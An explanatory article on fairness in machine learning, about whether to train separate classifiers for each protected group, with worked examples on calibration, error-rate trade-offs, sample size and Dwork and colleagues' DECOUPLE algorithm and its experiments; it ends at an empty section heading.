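# Separate classifiers for each protected group: accuracy, changing groups, calibration and cost

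## A shared model, or one model for each group

Banks, hospitals and courts use statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to default on a loan, fall ill or commit another offence. Usually one model covers everybody. The alternative is to use a separate model for each protected group, a set of people who share a sensitive attribute such as sex, race or age. Each model learns from its own group's records and applies only to that group's members. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) called such models "decoupled classifiers" in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*; other papers call them "split" classifiers. Researchers still compare the method with newer ones, as in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026).

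Separate models can be more accurate when the same facts about a person predict different outcomes in different groups. But each model has less data to learn from, and two people with identical records can get different results because one is a man and the other a woman.

### Training, loss and thresholds

A classifier is a rule that takes facts about a person, called features, and returns a label such as "high risk" or "low risk". Developers collect training data, which are records of people whose outcomes they already know, and use a computer to search a family of rules for the one with the smallest loss. The loss measures how bad the predictions are, and the simplest one counts mistakes. For models that output a probability, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A predicted risk of 90% then gives a loss of 0.11 if the event occurs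 and 2.30 if it does not, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

To turn a probability into a decision, somebody has to pick a decision threshold, the risk above which the bank refuses or the doctor treats. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) sets the threshold for detention before trial at the harm of detaining someone divided by the benefit of preventing a crime, so if the benefit is twice the harm, the threshold is 50%. Screening for diabetes is a small burden by comparison, and *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses a threshold of 1.5%.

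### Three designs

Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, is enough to illustrate the choice between a shared model and one for each group. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant (the intercept), and converts the sum into a probability with the function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Here $x$ is a person's features, $w$ the weights, $b$ the intercept and $g$ the person's group.

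| Design | Predicted risk | Numbers to estimate with 10 features and 5 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$ | 11 |
| Coupled | $\sigma(w \cdot x + b_g)$ | 15 |
| Decoupled | $\sigma(w_g \cdot x + b_g)$ | 55 |

The group-blind model is trained on everyone's data and does not take group membership as an input. The coupled model uses group membership only to shift the intercept, so a year of age or a point of blood pressure counts the same for everyone. The decoupled design fits a separate model to each group and shares nothing between them.

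Shifting the intercept for each group is often a reasonable compromise, but it cannot help when a feature is associated with higher risk in one group and lower risk in the other. For example, suppose a dataset has 300 men and 100 women, and a single feature equals +1 for half of each group and −1 for the other half. Among men, 80% of those with +1 have the event and 20% of those with −1 do. Among women, these percentages are reversed. Half of each group has the event, so both intercepts of the coupled model are zero, and because men outnumber women, the shared weight is positive, at 0.62. The model gives everyone with +1 a risk of 65% and everyone with −1 a risk of 35%. At a threshold of 50%, it misclassifies 20% of the men and 80% of the women.

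Changing only the intercept for women moves both of their predictions up or down together, so women with +1 still score above women with −1, which is the wrong order. At best, this puts all the women on the same side of the threshold and misclassifies half of them. Using a separate weight for each group (1.39 for men, −1.39 for women) reduces the error to 20% in both.

Dwork and colleagues give a more extreme version, in which the feature predicts the outcome perfectly in each group but with opposite signs. No single linear classifier can then do better than chance on both groups, even with group membership as an input. They use the term "cost of coupling" for the accuracy that a family of models can lose by sharing parameters across groups.

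Real groups seldom differ this much, but milder mismatches can also leave some groups worse off. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained a logistic regression to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, then added sex and age band as inputs in the coupled way. Error over the whole training set fell from 20.4% to 19.4%, but it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. These intersectional groups, which combine several attributes, are small. There were 49 men under 30, so the increase for them amounts to one or two people. The paper reports the same effects on test data, but these figures are better evidence that error can rise for some groups while the average falls than of how much it rises.

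A developer can also add interaction terms, which let a feature's weight vary by group. If every feature has such a term for every group, the coupled model becomes the decoupled one.

### What a score means within a group

A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies. For example, among 100 people with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30 should have the event. The model is calibrated within a group if this holds for that group's members alone. A shared model can be perfectly calibrated overall but miscalibrated within a group.

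Suppose 100 men and 100 women have the same raised blood value, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women go on to have a heart attack. A group-blind model cannot distinguish the men's records from the women's, so it gives everyone a 30% risk. That matches the rate across all 200 people, but it is ten percentage points too low for the men and ten too high for the women. Separate models trained on each group would minimize their loss by predicting 40% for the men and 20% for the women, which matches the rate in each group.

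A coupled model could also fit this pattern by giving men a higher intercept, but not if the gap between the groups varied with the blood value. For example, if men and women with a normal value both had a risk of 10%, no constant shift could fit both the normal and the raised values.

The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE). For yes-or-no outcomes, in the form that *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses to grade forecasts, one sorts $m$ predictions into bands of predicted risk and computes

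$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{m_b}{m}\,\lvert \hat{o}_b - \hat{p}_b \rvert$$

where $m_b$ is the number of people in band $b$, $\hat{o}_b$ the share of them who had the event and $\hat{p}_b$ their average predicted risk. In the heart attack example the shared model has an ECE of zero over everybody and of 0.10 within each group. The measure has known weaknesses. It changes with the number and width of the bands, and, as Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, points out, a low value does not mean high accuracy: a model that gives every single person the average risk scores a perfect zero and is useless for telling people apart.

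Chohlas-Wood and colleagues fitted diabetes risk models to data from about 18,000 American adults in a national health survey. Close to 2% of Asian patients with a race-blind risk of 1.15% had diabetes, while 1.3% of White patients with a race-blind risk of 1.9% did. Both errors cross the 1.5% screening threshold, so the race-blind model would leave unscreened nearly 14% of Asian patients who stood to benefit, and would screen about 9% of White patients for whom the test's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Adding race and ethnicity as inputs removed these systematic errors.

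*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) found the same miscalibration and that the same repair worked, but the net benefit was limited. This makes sense because a better risk estimate mostly changes decisions for people near the threshold, which is set where screening and not screening are about equally good.

A miscalibrated score doesn't always call for fully separate models. COMPAS is a commercial score from one to ten that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a seven reoffended at about the same rate as men with a five, and this two-point gap persisted across the scale. Such a steady gap suggests that a shared model with a different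 intercept for each sex would be enough.

### Why calibrated scores give unequal error rates

Calibration starts from the score and looks at what happened afterwards. Error rates start from what happened. The false positive rate is the share of people without the event whom the classifier flags as high risk, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the event whom it misses. (Group error, the share of a group's members whom the classifier gets wrong, mixes the two.)

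ProPublica reported in 2016 that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk COMPAS label. Northpointe, the developer, answered that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Both claims were right, as a small example shows. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives everyone a risk of either 60% or 20%, and the court or clinic acts on any risk above 50%.

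| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 60% | 500 | 250 |
| Score of 20% | 500 | 750 |
| Events | 400 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The scores mean the same thing for both sexes and the threshold is the same, yet innocent men are more than twice as likely to get flagged and the model misses twice the share of women's events. The whole difference comes from the base rates, the shares of each group who have the event: 40% and 30%. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the link into one equation. With $p$ for the base rate and PPV for the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who do have the event,

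$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

PPV is 60% for both sexes in the table. If the base rate $p$ differs between groups and PPV does not, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Base rates differ in the Broward County data, where 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

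Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the general result for scores without a threshold. Calibration within groups, equal average scores among people with the event and equal average scores among people without it can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. A short proof, along the lines of Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, takes a few lines. Let $m_1$ be the average score of people with the event and $m_0$ that of people without it, and suppose both are the same in groups $A$ and $B$. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so $p_g = p_g m_1 + (1-p_g)m_0$ in each. Subtract one group's equation from the other's and

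$$p_A - p_B = (p_A - p_B)(m_1 - m_0).$$

If the base rates differ, $m_1 - m_0$ must be 1. That means everyone who has the event gets a score of 100%, and everyone else gets 0%.

None of this depends on how a developer computes the score, so it applies to decoupled classifiers too. They also do not equalise treatment rates. In the heart attack example, if people with a risk score above 25% are treated, all 200 people receive treatment under the shared score of 30%, but every man and no woman does under the corrected scores. In the diabetes data, using race-aware scores with a single threshold of 1.5% means screening 93% of Asian and 76% of White patients, with false negative rates of below 0.1% and 1.7% respectively.

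The theorem still allows a separate threshold for each group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculate that screening White patients with a risk above 0.9% and Asian patients with a risk above 2.5% would bring both groups' false negative rates to 0.7%. But it would also mean testing low-risk White patients and passing over Asian patients at higher risk. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a procedure for publishing both calibrated scores and yes-or-no summaries with equal error rates across groups, and applies it to COMPAS.

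People disagree about whether equal error rates are a good goal. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider them a poor target, because they expect accurate scores to produce unequal error rates when groups differ in risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the answer depends on the use: equal false positive rates matter in detention, where a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended, while a physician who applies one threshold to every patient needs calibration above all.

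### Less data for each model

Everything so far assumed that the models had learned the true frequencies. With unlimited data they would, and a separate model could never be worse for its group than the shared one, since it could always copy the shared weights. With finite data, a model also learns chance patterns in its training records, so it does worse on new people than on those records. This is called overfitting. If the true risk is 20%, the frequency in a sample of 1,000 people will typically be off by about one percentage point, and in a sample of ten by about thirteen. Dividing the data by group leaves each model with fewer records, which increases these errors, most of all for the smallest group. The decoupled design also has more numbers to estimate.

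Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, fitted the same seven-variable logistic regression to 8,830 heart attack patients and then to 500 from the same population. They tested both models on 32,000 other patients, of whom about 7% died within 30 days. The average gap between predicted and actual risk was 0.4 percentage points for the model fitted to 8,830 patients and 1.6 for the model fitted to 500. Because the population was the same, this fourfold difference comes from having less data.

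Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) calculate in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* that a model predicting acute kidney injury from nine parameters requires data from at least 511 people. Adding five terms for ethnicity, as in the coupled design, raises the minimum to 795. Six separate models would require roughly 511 people in each ethnic group, over 3,000 in all, if the groups had similar event rates and were equally predictable. These minimums are for predictions that are sound on average, and individual predictions can still be very uncertain. With 795 people in total, the 95% uncertainty interval around one patient's risk is on average 13 percentage points wide for White patients and 35 for Asian patients.

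Small groups also make calibration harder to measure. ECE and similar metrics add up absolute gaps, so random noise in either direction increases the measured error. When Sadatsafavi and colleagues checked their well-calibrated model on only 500 patients, the apparent gap was 1.3 points instead of 0.4. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) reports a model that seemed worse calibrated for people with dark skin until the researchers accounted for the different group sizes. A raw comparison between a large and a small group therefore makes the small group's calibration look worse than it is, and sometimes shows a problem that doesn't exist.

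Separate models can therefore raise or lower accuracy, and only real cases can show how often groups differ enough to make up for training each model on less data. Cases are also needed to show whether each group does at least as well with its own model as with the group-blind one (rationality) or with another group's (envy-freeness), and whether calibration improves or worsens when accuracy rises. How much of a model to separate is unclear too. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) found that separate classifiers on top of shared image features could make results worse for disadvantaged groups. Other open questions are whether a hospital can add a group or retrain one group's model after launch without changing the others, who would maintain five models instead of one, and whether an employer, an insurer or a court can legally use separate models at all.

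## The 2018 decoupling algorithm and its test on 45 datasets

Training a separate model for each group leaves two practical problems. A developer may have a goal that involves several groups at once, such as flagging the same share of men and women, which no group's model can meet alone. Some groups also have too little data for a model of their own. In *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning*, Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2018) presented an algorithm for both problems, proved that a shared model can perform worse than separate ones, and tested the algorithm on public datasets.

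### The cost of coupling

Dwork and colleagues define the cost of coupling as the largest possible difference, over all populations, between the loss of the best shared classifier in a family, such as all linear ones, and the loss of the best set of separate ones:

$$\max_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\ell_{\mathcal{D}}(c)-\min_{c_1,\dots,c_K\in\mathcal{C}}\ell_{\mathcal{D}}(c_1,\dots,c_K)\Big]$$

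Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of people and outcomes, $\mathcal{C}$ is the family of classifiers and $K$ is the number of groups. If the cost is 0.25, there is a population in which, whichever shared classifier is used, at least one group could lower its own loss by 0.25 or more by switching to another classifier in $\mathcal{C}$. This is because the overall loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot fall by 0.25 unless at least one group's loss falls by at least that much.

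Dwork and colleagues proved that the cost is at least 1/4 for linear regression with squared error, for linear separators (rules that answer yes when a weighted sum reaches a threshold) and for decision trees with a limited number of leaves. For the linear families, a population split equally among four kinds of people is enough to prove it.

| Group $g$ | Feature $x$ | Outcome $y$ |
|---|---|---|
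| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The outcome is 1 exactly when $x$ and $g$ differ, a pattern known as parity. Separate linear models predict it perfectly, with $y=x$ in group 0 and $y=1-x$ in group 1. A shared linear regression predicts $z = wx + vg + b$. Write $z_{gx}$ for its prediction for each kind of person. Whatever the weights are,

$$z_{00}+z_{11}=z_{01}+z_{10},$$

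because both sides equal $w+v+2b$. The true outcomes break this rule, since they add up to 0 on the left and 2 on the right. So if $e$ is the prediction minus the outcome, $e_{00}+e_{11}-e_{01}-e_{10}=2$. The sizes of the four errors therefore add up to at least 2 and average at least 1/2. A mean of squares is never smaller than the square of the mean, so the mean squared error is at least 1/4. Predicting 1/2 for everybody achieves exactly 1/4, here and in any other population with outcomes of 0 and 1, so the cost of coupling for linear regression is exactly 1/4.

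The same equation rules out a perfect linear separator, which would need $z_{00}$ and $z_{11}$ below the threshold and the other two at or above it, making the two sums unequal. Any linear separator therefore mislabels at least one of the four kinds of people, for an error of at least 25%. For example, the rule "yes if $x$ or $g$ is 1" is wrong only for people with $x=1$ in group 1, who make up half of that group.

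A decision tree classifies people by yes-or-no tests, which can include a test for group membership. If its size is unlimited, it can contain a separate tree for each group, so the cost of coupling is zero. For trees limited to $2^s$ leaves, the proof uses the parity of $s+1$ yes-or-no facts, one of which is the group. A tree for one group can compute this with $2^s$ leaves, because it needs to test only the other $s$ facts. In a shared tree, any leaf reached before all $s+1$ facts have been tested is wrong for half the people who reach it. Each remaining leaf holds at most $1/2^{s+1}$ of the population, and there are at most $2^s$ of them, so together they hold at most half the population. The rest are misclassified half the time, so the overall error is at least 1/4.

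Part of the cost of coupling arises because the decoupled design is allowed a larger model. Two trees have twice as many leaves as one, and a shared tree with twice the limit would also predict parity perfectly. A shared regression could do so with one interaction term, since $y=x+g-2xg$. The cost of coupling is also a worst case over all possible populations, so a hospital cannot use it to estimate how much it would gain from decoupling on its own patients. Later researchers instead defined a measure for a particular distribution.

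### Training candidates and choosing a combination

The algorithm, DECOUPLE, needs a joint loss, a cost that the developer computes over all groups together. It can include both mistakes and differences between groups. The steps are:

1. Divide the training data by group.
2. For each group, train several candidate classifiers that flag different numbers of people. Most training methods produce a score, so trying different thresholds is usually enough.
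3. Compute the joint loss for every combination of one candidate per group, and keep the combination with the lowest.

Suppose a clinic has data on 100 men, 50 of whom had a heart attack, and 100 women, 30 of whom did. Training produces three candidate classifiers for each sex.

| Candidate | People flagged | False positives | False negatives | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 1 | 30 | 2 | 22 | 24 |
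| Men 2 | 50 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Men 3 | 60 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Women 1 | 20 | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Women 2 | 30 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Women 3 | 50 | 23 | 3 | 26 |

For each of the nine combinations, the next table gives the error over all 200 people and the percentage-point gap between the shares of men and women flagged.

| | Women 1 | Women 2 | Women 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men 1 | 21%, gap 10 | 19%, gap 0 | 25%, gap 20 |
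| Men 2 | 17%, gap 30 | 15%, gap 20 | 21%, gap 0 |
| Men 3 | 19%, gap 40 | 17%, gap 30 | 23%, gap 10 |

If the joint loss counts only mistakes, DECOUPLE picks Men 2 and Women 2, with an error of 15%. If the clinic also wants to flag equal shares of both sexes, it can use the joint loss $(1-\lambda)\times\text{error}+\lambda\times\text{gap}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the gap between those shares. The joint loss is then $15+5\lambda$ for Men 2 and Women 2 and $19-19\lambda$ for Men 1 and Women 2, so DECOUPLE switches to Men 1 and Women 2 once $\lambda$ passes 1/6.

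Women keep the same classifier after the switch, but men get one that misses 22 of their 50 heart attacks instead of 8. If being flagged means getting treatment, this is a lot of harm to accept for equal shares, and a developer who looked only at the gap would not notice it.

The algorithm can keep just one candidate classifier for each number of people flagged, because false positives minus false negatives always equals the number flagged minus the number of events. So among classifiers that flag 30 men, the one with the fewest errors also has the fewest false positives and the fewest false negatives.

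The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of groups. A group of 1,000 people can have up to 1,001 candidates, which makes about a million combinations for two such groups and $10^{15}$ for five. Evaluating each combination takes little arithmetic because the developer can count every candidate's errors in advance. If the goal fixes how many people to flag in each group, the developer needs only one training run per group and no search. When a group is added, the developer trains candidates only for that group but has to choose a combination for all groups again.

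### Which joint losses work

Keeping only the most accurate candidates makes sense only if the joint loss is monotonic. Dwork and colleagues use this term for a joint loss that never falls when a group's error rises and the number of people flagged in each group stays fixed. For example, suppose a classifier flags a woman who stays healthy and misses a woman who has a heart attack. Flagging the second woman instead of the first must not increase the joint loss.

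For any monotonic joint loss, DECOUPLE finds the lowest value that any set of classifiers from the family can reach on the training data. This is because, for each group's classifier in the best possible set, the algorithm has a candidate that flags the same number of people in that group with no more mistakes. Substituting these candidates cannot raise the joint loss, and the resulting set is one of the combinations the algorithm compares. The proof assumes that training finds the classifier with the fewest mistakes for each number of flags, which standard methods only approximate. The result applies only to the training data.

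Monotonic losses include the total number of mistakes, penalties for flagging unequal numbers or unequal shares of each group, and fixed quotas. But Dwork and colleagues list a penalty on unequal false negative rates as an exception. This limitation matters because unequal error rates were the complaint against COMPAS.

A joint loss that penalizes unequal group error shows what goes wrong. Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ be the errors of two groups and $\lambda$ the weight on the difference:

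$$(1-\lambda)(\ell_1+\ell_2)+\lambda\,\lvert\ell_1-\ell_2\rvert.$$

If group 1 has the higher error, this simplifies to $\ell_1+(1-2\lambda)\,\ell_2$. Lowering group 2's error then reduces the joint loss if $\lambda$ is below 1/2 but increases it if $\lambda$ is above 1/2. The loss is therefore monotonic only if $\lambda$ is at most 1/2.

Suppose the error is 20% for women, which no classifier can lower, and 10% for men. A developer could deliberately make the men's classifier worse until its error is also 20%.

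| Weight $\lambda$ | Joint loss with men at 10% | Joint loss with men at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

At a weight of 0.7, the worse classifier has the lower joint loss, although it benefits no woman. At 0.5, the joint loss equals the error of the worst-off group, so the men's error doesn't affect it as long as it stays below the women's. A developer who uses this weight should break ties in favor of accuracy.

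DECOUPLE would not usually select a deliberately bad classifier, because it keeps only the most accurate candidate for each number of flags, but some of these candidates are still poor. If the clinic cared only about the gap in errors ($\lambda=1$), the pair Men 1 and Women 3, with 24 and 26 errors, would tie with the pair Men 2 and Women 2, with 16 and 14.

Dwork and colleagues compare the problem to that of a teacher who wants a minority group to catch up within one semester. If no curriculum can do that, minimizing a loss that puts too much weight on the gap leads the teacher to misteach the better students. They conclude that a gap can be a good measure of unfairness but a bad thing to optimize. They allow that someone might prefer a lottery to any inequity and so deliberately choose a weight above 1/2.

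Philosophers call this outcome levelling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that it is common in methods that enforce equality between groups and can rarely be justified, especially in medicine, where a less accurate test harms patients. They object to losses that do nothing for the disadvantaged group. Improving one group's detection rate can still be worthwhile even if it somewhat lowers accuracy. They propose setting minimum rates instead, such as a share of cancers that the system must detect in every group.

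Meta, for example, changed how it delivers ads under a legal settlement that required smaller differences between groups. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found in tests with real ads that the differences shrank by the settlement's measure. But the change also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads for opportunities. The settlement did not prohibit reaching equality this way.

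Measuring only the gap between groups can also make an improvement look like a failure. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* trained separate classifiers to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in three racial groups. It measured AUC, the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random person without it. AUC for the worst-off group rose from 78.1% to 80.4%, but the gap between the best and worst groups widened from 6.6 to 7.2 percentage points.

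The same researchers tried a rule for choosing each group's model that keeps the gap between groups small without making any group worse off than under the shared model. In one of three runs with the glaucoma data divided by sex, one sex received the shared model under this rule, with an AUC of 82.0%, although its own model would have reached 83.1%. This reduced the gap from 0.95 to 0.15 points. A developer can therefore follow a rule against harm and still withhold an improvement from one group for the sake of equality.

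*Yielding Fairness* (2026) makes the same criticism of gap penalties in a setting where people object to a system's decisions. It requires instead that no group's level of objections rise. The groups can remain unequal, but nobody can narrow the gap by increasing objections in the group with fewer.

### Using other groups' data

For small groups, Dwork and colleagues add transfer learning. They train group $k$'s classifier on everyone's data but give people outside the group a reduced weight $\theta$. Training then minimizes

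$$n_k\,\hat\ell_k(c)+\theta\,n_{-k}\,\hat\ell_{-k}(c),$$

where $n_k$ is the number of examples from the group, $n_{-k}$ the number from all other groups, and the two $\hat\ell$ terms are the classifier's error rates on those examples. A weight of 0 means fully separate training. A weight of 1 treats every example equally, as a shared model does.

Data from other groups are more useful when the available classifiers rank similarly across groups. Suppose replacing classifier A with classifier B reduces error by five percentage points for men and two for women, a difference of three points. $\Delta$ is the largest such difference over all pairs of classifiers and pairs of groups. It can be small even if every classifier is much less accurate for women than for men, because it depends only on how much error changes from one classifier to another.

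With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of the classifier that comes out of training exceeds that of the best available one for the group by no more than

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\,(n_k+\theta^2 n_{-k})\,\log(2|\mathcal{C}|/\delta)}+\theta\, n_{-k}\,\Delta}{n_k+\theta\, n_{-k}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of classifiers in the family. The square-root term reflects chance patterns in the data and shrinks with more examples. The term with $\Delta$ reflects the mismatch between groups and grows with $\theta$. The classifiers being compared flag the same number of people in the group, since the algorithm trains a candidate for each number.

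To see when outside data help, start from $\theta=0$, where the bound is $r=\sqrt{(2/n_k)\log(2|\mathcal{C}|/\delta)}$. Giving the other groups a very small weight changes the bound by approximately $(\theta n_{-k}/n_k)(\Delta-r)$. That is an improvement only if $r$ is larger than $\Delta$. The best weight is therefore zero once

$$n_k\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{C}|}{\delta}.$$

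A group's classifier should be trained without data from other groups once the uncertainty from the group's own data is smaller than the mismatch between groups. With 1,000 classifiers, $\delta=0.05$ and $\Delta=0.1$, this takes about 2,100 examples. It takes about 8,500 if the groups are more alike and $\Delta$ is 0.05, and about 530 if $\Delta$ is 0.2.

For a group below the threshold, even a small weight can help a lot. Suppose there are 200 women and 2,000 men, with the other numbers as before. The bound on the women's extra error, in percentage points, is as follows:

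| Weight $\theta$ on men's data | Part from chance | Part from mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.6 | 0 | 32.6 |
| 0.1 | 17.1 | 5.0 | 22.1 |
| 0.46 (the best weight) | 10.3 | 8.2 | 18.5 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 9.1 | 18.9 |

In this example the best weight is barely better than giving the men's data full weight, while fully separate training is far worse.

These figures allow for unlucky samples and difficult cases, so actual errors are usually much smaller. The required sample sizes also depend on how one counts classifiers. A linear model with eleven numbers stored at 32 bits each has up to $2^{352}$ versions, which raises the threshold from 2,100 examples to about 50,000. Developers seldom know $\Delta$, so Dwork and colleagues suggest choosing $\theta$ by cross-validation, which means trying several weights and keeping the one that works best on data held out from training.

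The paper also gives a guarantee for the whole algorithm with transfer learning. With enough data, its joint loss is close to or below that of the best shared classifier, and the allowance for chance shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the total number of examples. But the allowance is large. For two groups, 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, one term alone is about 65 percentage points when the joint loss is the overall error rate. The theorem shows that the method works with enough data, but a clinic with a few thousand patients would need to test it on real data.

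### The test on 45 datasets

Dwork and colleagues ran their test on data from OpenML, a public repository. They took problems with at most twenty features and rescaled the outcomes to between 0 and 1. They had no sensitive attributes, so they substituted the first yes-or-no feature with at least 100 examples for each answer. They limited each of the two resulting groups to 10,000 examples. They downloaded 47 datasets and discarded two that linear regression could predict almost perfectly, leaving 45.

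On each dataset, they compared three kinds of least-squares linear regression: group-blind, coupled, and separate for each group with transfer learning. They measured squared error within each group and averaged the two figures, so both groups counted equally. They trained on four fifths of the data and tested on the rest, five times in all. Within each training set, they chose $\theta$ separately for each group from zero and a range of powers of two up to 1.

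Decoupling with transfer learning reduced the loss on many datasets and increased it on far fewer. Without transfer learning, the coupled regression was clearly better than the decoupled ones on some datasets. So the gains depended partly on transfer learning, and even some groups with hundreds or thousands of examples did better when training included other groups' data.

Some of this success comes from including a weight of 1 among the options, which let a group use something close to a shared model whenever separate training did badly on held-out data. This is useful in practice, but it means the result is evidence for choosing how much to separate rather than for always separating.

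The measure probably also favored decoupling. It gave both groups equal weight, while an ordinary shared regression minimizes the average error over all examples and so fits the larger group more closely. A shared regression with extra weight on the smaller group would have been a harder baseline to beat.

It is hard to judge how large the gains were because the paper plots one point per dataset but gives no table of errors or count of wins and losses. The 45 datasets are also not fully independent. Several entries in the list of 47 are probably versions of the same data, since the substitute attribute is the wife's education in two entries, "buying" in two, "parents" in two and "click" in three.

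The substitute attributes limit what the test can show about people. They include the top-left square of a game board and the row of a white king, and there is no reason to expect these to divide data the way sex or race does. The test also left out DECOUPLE's central step, the choice among combinations of models. When the joint loss is the average of the two group losses, each group's best model is the best choice regardless of which model the other group gets.

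*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* later tested separate image classifiers without transfer learning. On the glaucoma data, which had equal numbers from three racial groups and nearly equal numbers of men and women, separate classifiers for men and women raised overall AUC from 81.6% to 84.4%. On skin images with less balanced groups, overall AUC fell from 84.1% to 83.6%. When the groups were divided by age, AUC for the worst-off group fell from 75.1% to 73.7%. These are averages over three runs, and the datasets differ in more than balance, but the pattern fits the finding that small groups need other groups' data.

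### A search for women in suits

Dwork and colleagues also expected a shared classifier to favor members of a minority who look like the majority, which they call majority feature bias. Their example was a classifier that recognizes suits in photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. The training data had 462 images of men in suits and 44 of women in suits, along with 633 images of men and 662 of women without suits.

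They used an existing neural network to turn the images into features and trained linear classifiers on those features. They trained the shared classifier on all the images. For the decoupled design, they trained one classifier on the men's suits and another on the women's suits. Both also used all the images without suits, so their training data overlapped.

They then compared the ten images of women that each design ranked as most likely to show a suit. Eight images were in both top tens. One of the two that were only in the shared classifier's top ten showed a woman in a tuxedo, a style more typical of men. Adding gender as an input to the shared classifier did not change its top ten.

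In cross-validation, both designs were 94.5% accurate, and the shared classifier correctly found one more suit. This accuracy is not very informative for women, since labelling every woman "no suit" would be right for 94% of them. Dwork and colleagues call the experiment anecdotal and do not claim that the effect is general, because the sample was small and they made several decisions by hand. A difference of two images could easily be due to chance.

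### Misuse and the choice of groups

The algorithm does not ensure that its goal is fair, and Dwork and colleagues warn that somebody could use decoupling with a badly chosen joint loss to discriminate. For example, a lender could require approvals for 50% of one group and 5% of another, and DECOUPLE would find the most accurate classifiers that met this quota. The algorithm's monotonicity condition would not rule the quota out, because the quota is a monotonic loss. Dwork and colleagues also note that using different methods for different groups is illegal for some purposes in some places, and give hiring as an example.

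Another difficulty is deciding what the groups are. The algorithm treats each person's group as known, but records can be missing or unclear, and people may disagree about the categories. Dwork and colleagues say they do not know which intersectional groups to include or how far to subdivide. Two sexes, five age bands and five ethnic groups make 50 intersectional groups. At 2,100 examples each, separate training would need 105,000 examples even if the groups were the same size. With three candidate classifiers per group, there would be about $7\times10^{23}$ combinations of classifiers to compare.

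Later theory can handle many groups without splitting the data. In *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, Rothblum and Yona (2021) look for a single predictor that does almost as well in every group as the best classifier for that group. The groups can overlap, so a woman of 65 counts as a woman, as a person over 60 and as a woman over 60. For suitable losses, the data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

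Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, give a method that builds a list of rules. It starts with one classifier for everybody. Whenever some group could do noticeably better with another classifier, the method puts a rule for that group at the top of the list. The result is easy to read, but the guarantee for every group depends partly on the size of the smallest one. A more complicated method, which makes some of its predictions at random, removes this dependence. It limits each group's extra loss to roughly

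$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{C}|\,|\mathcal{G}|)}{n_g}},$$

where $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of groups and $n_g$ the number of examples from the group in question. With 1,000 classifiers, going from 10 groups to 1,000 raises this bound by only about 22%. Reducing a group from 2,000 examples to 20 makes it ten times larger. Defining many groups is therefore cheap in itself, and the cost comes from how small they are.

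The best known bounds come from Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026), *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning*. Their sharpest results assume that the family contains a perfect classifier for each group. If a group is chosen before seeing the data, the expected error on that group falls in proportion to $1/n$. If the guarantee has to cover whichever group turns out worst, the rate is in general no better than $\log n/n$. An auditor who searches the results for the worst-served group should therefore expect a somewhat weaker guarantee than one who chose the group beforehand.

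## When splitting pays: theory and a test on 40 datasets

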